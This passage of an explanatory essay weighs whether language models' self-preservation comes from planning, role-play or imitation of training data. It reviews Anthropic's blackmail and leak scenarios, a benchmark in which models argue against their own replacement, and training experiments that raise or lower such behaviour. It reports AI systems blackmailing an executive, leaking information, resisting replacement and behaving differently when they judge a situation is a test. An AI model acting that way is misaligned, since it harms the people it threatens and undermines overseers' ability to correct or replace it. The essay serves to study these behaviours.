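With neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only a single leak.

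GPT-4.1 behaved much as a planner would. It blackmailed the executive when its replacement would abandon its goal, but never when it faced only the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way. In the threat-only version, the researchers gave it no goal, and the emails said that its successor had the same priorities and performed better. A planner that believed those emails would have had little reason to resist replacement. Some models did not believe them, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, mistaken reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up, and suspects a mixture.

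The leaks cannot have been self-preservation, because the company had guaranteed that the model would keep running. A goal was enough to cause harm.

Critics see much of this behaviour as role-play. The researchers had deliberately made every harmless option look hopeless, and had adjusted the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved. Quanta Magazine describes a similar experiment, in which a chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy at all costs and an email then explained its coming shutdown in great detail. Hinton said of that experiment, "They want to survive like we do." A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by a scenario's design. It also notes that researchers have tested sudden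 crises but not slower or subtler behaviour.

Hints in the prompt do not seem to fully explain self-preserving behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models under survival pressure and offered them a list of actions, some of them harmful. When it removed the harmful actions, and then the whole list, models still chose risky behaviour at comparable rates. But the survival pressure remained in the prompt, so the models could still have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

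Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If these statements reflect how it reached its decisions, it was not just playing along with a perceived test. But a model can follow the pattern of a thriller without writing that it is in one. Even role-played blackmail would be harmful if an agent sent the threats from a real email account.

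Another objection is that models may resist shutdown because their instructions are unclear. An agent that has to finish ten problems, and learns after the third that it will be shut down, has to guess which instruction takes priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised a doubt of this kind about a 2025 experiment on shutdown resistance, as Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. If they are right, clear instructions should remove the resistance. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, explicitly forbidding the model to use people's private affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent, and unclear instructions can hardly explain the remaining cases.

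### Changing the prompt

Migliarini and colleagues looked for self-preservation without a crisis. In their test, a model compares the benchmark scores of two AI systems and recommends whether a company should switch from one to the other. The model does this twice with the same scores, first as the system in use and then as the proposed replacement. The replacement always has the higher average score, by up to 5 percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when playing that system, but recommends switching when playing the replacement.

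In a test of 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, 13 had self-preservation rates above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.5 per cent. Models in the role of the old system often mentioned switching costs that they dismissed in the role of its replacement.

Migliarini and colleagues then added sentences to the prompt for two versions of the Qwen3-30B model, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the self-preservation rates in per cent.

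| What the addition told the model | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9 | 16.7 |
| The company will also ask a competitor | 81.4 | 38.9 |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| Accept replacement | 32.1 | 3.2 |

The models resisted less when the successor was a continuation of themselves. A planner might do this because such a successor would probably share its goals, but a model imitating people could do the same, since people often accept a successor who will carry on their work. The difference is also modest, and the reasoning version's baseline varied so much between runs that its drop could be due to chance.

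Reasoning time is more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned more, its rate fell from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent. If the tendency came from planning, more time to plan should have strengthened it. But the models may also have used the extra time to work out that they were being tested, and the reasoning version of Qwen did score lower when it was told this in the prompt.

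The test may measure advocacy rather than self-preservation. Someone who sells dishwashers will find reasons to prefer whichever brand is paying, and those reasons have nothing to do with preserving the dishwasher. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the two systems from outside, and the models could then recognise the better one. This shows that they understood the scores, but an outside judge has no side to argue for, so the comparison doesn't separate self-preservation from advocacy. A better control would have the model argue for one of two dishwashers and then for the other.

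A low self-preservation score does not always reflect good judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival at least half the time, including some with worse results. It may have been accepting any challenger regardless of the results.

### Changing the training

Changing what a model learns gives better evidence of where a tendency comes from than prompting does, though a prompt can show when the tendency appears. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that favoured keeping the model in operation. Some answers gave the model a personal stake. For example, when asked whether it was alive, the model said that it was not alive biologically and then explained why its continued operation mattered. Other answers mentioned only practical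 losses, such as unfinished work. In conversations across 36 scenarios, the models trained on the personal answers defended their own continuation most strongly. Example answers were therefore enough to produce the behaviour, without selection or any reward for finishing tasks.

Anthropic has used similar methods to find out why its own models resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

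- Training meant to improve the model's behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Bad habits had carried over from other training, such as training for ability.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the model behaved this way largely because the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which gave little guidance to an agent with tools and an email account. On their account, the model treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI character would.

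Two of their experiments support this. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a name other than Claude. A name should make no difference to a planner, but it would matter if the behaviour came from a character the model was playing. The researchers also found that training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

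This suggests that evolution could influence a network indirectly, through its training data. Language models learn partly from stories about machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Zador and LeCun mention HAL as an example of how fiction misrepresents AI, and they may be right about AI in general. But the people who wrote those stories had an evolved fear of death and gave it to their imaginary machines, so a network trained on the stories could reproduce self-preserving behaviour without ever having faced selection for it.

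Imitation therefore has the best experimental support so far, at least for the Claude models. The case against reward as the cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues report that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, and infer that this kind of training did not cause it. But their experiment used tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about long programming or business tasks, where a model may lose its reward by stopping early. They also say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

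An inherited disposition of this kind seems fairly easy to change. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained the values behind the decision. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma worked at least as well with far less text, even though nobody in them threatened the AI. That would be surprising if the blackmail came from a separate survival drive, but it makes sense if it came from the character the model had adopted.

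According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. The later models did not train on such scenarios, so their scores are more convincing, but they may have learned about the published test from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

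During ordinary use, nothing like natural selection restores a language model's self-preservation, so once developers have trained it away, it may not return. Further training could bring it back, either deliberately, as in the experiment with the personal answers, or as a side effect of rewarding the model for finishing tasks. To test for that side effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks and occasionally interrupt both. One copy would lose its reward whenever an interruption left a task unfinished, and the other would earn full reward for stopping.
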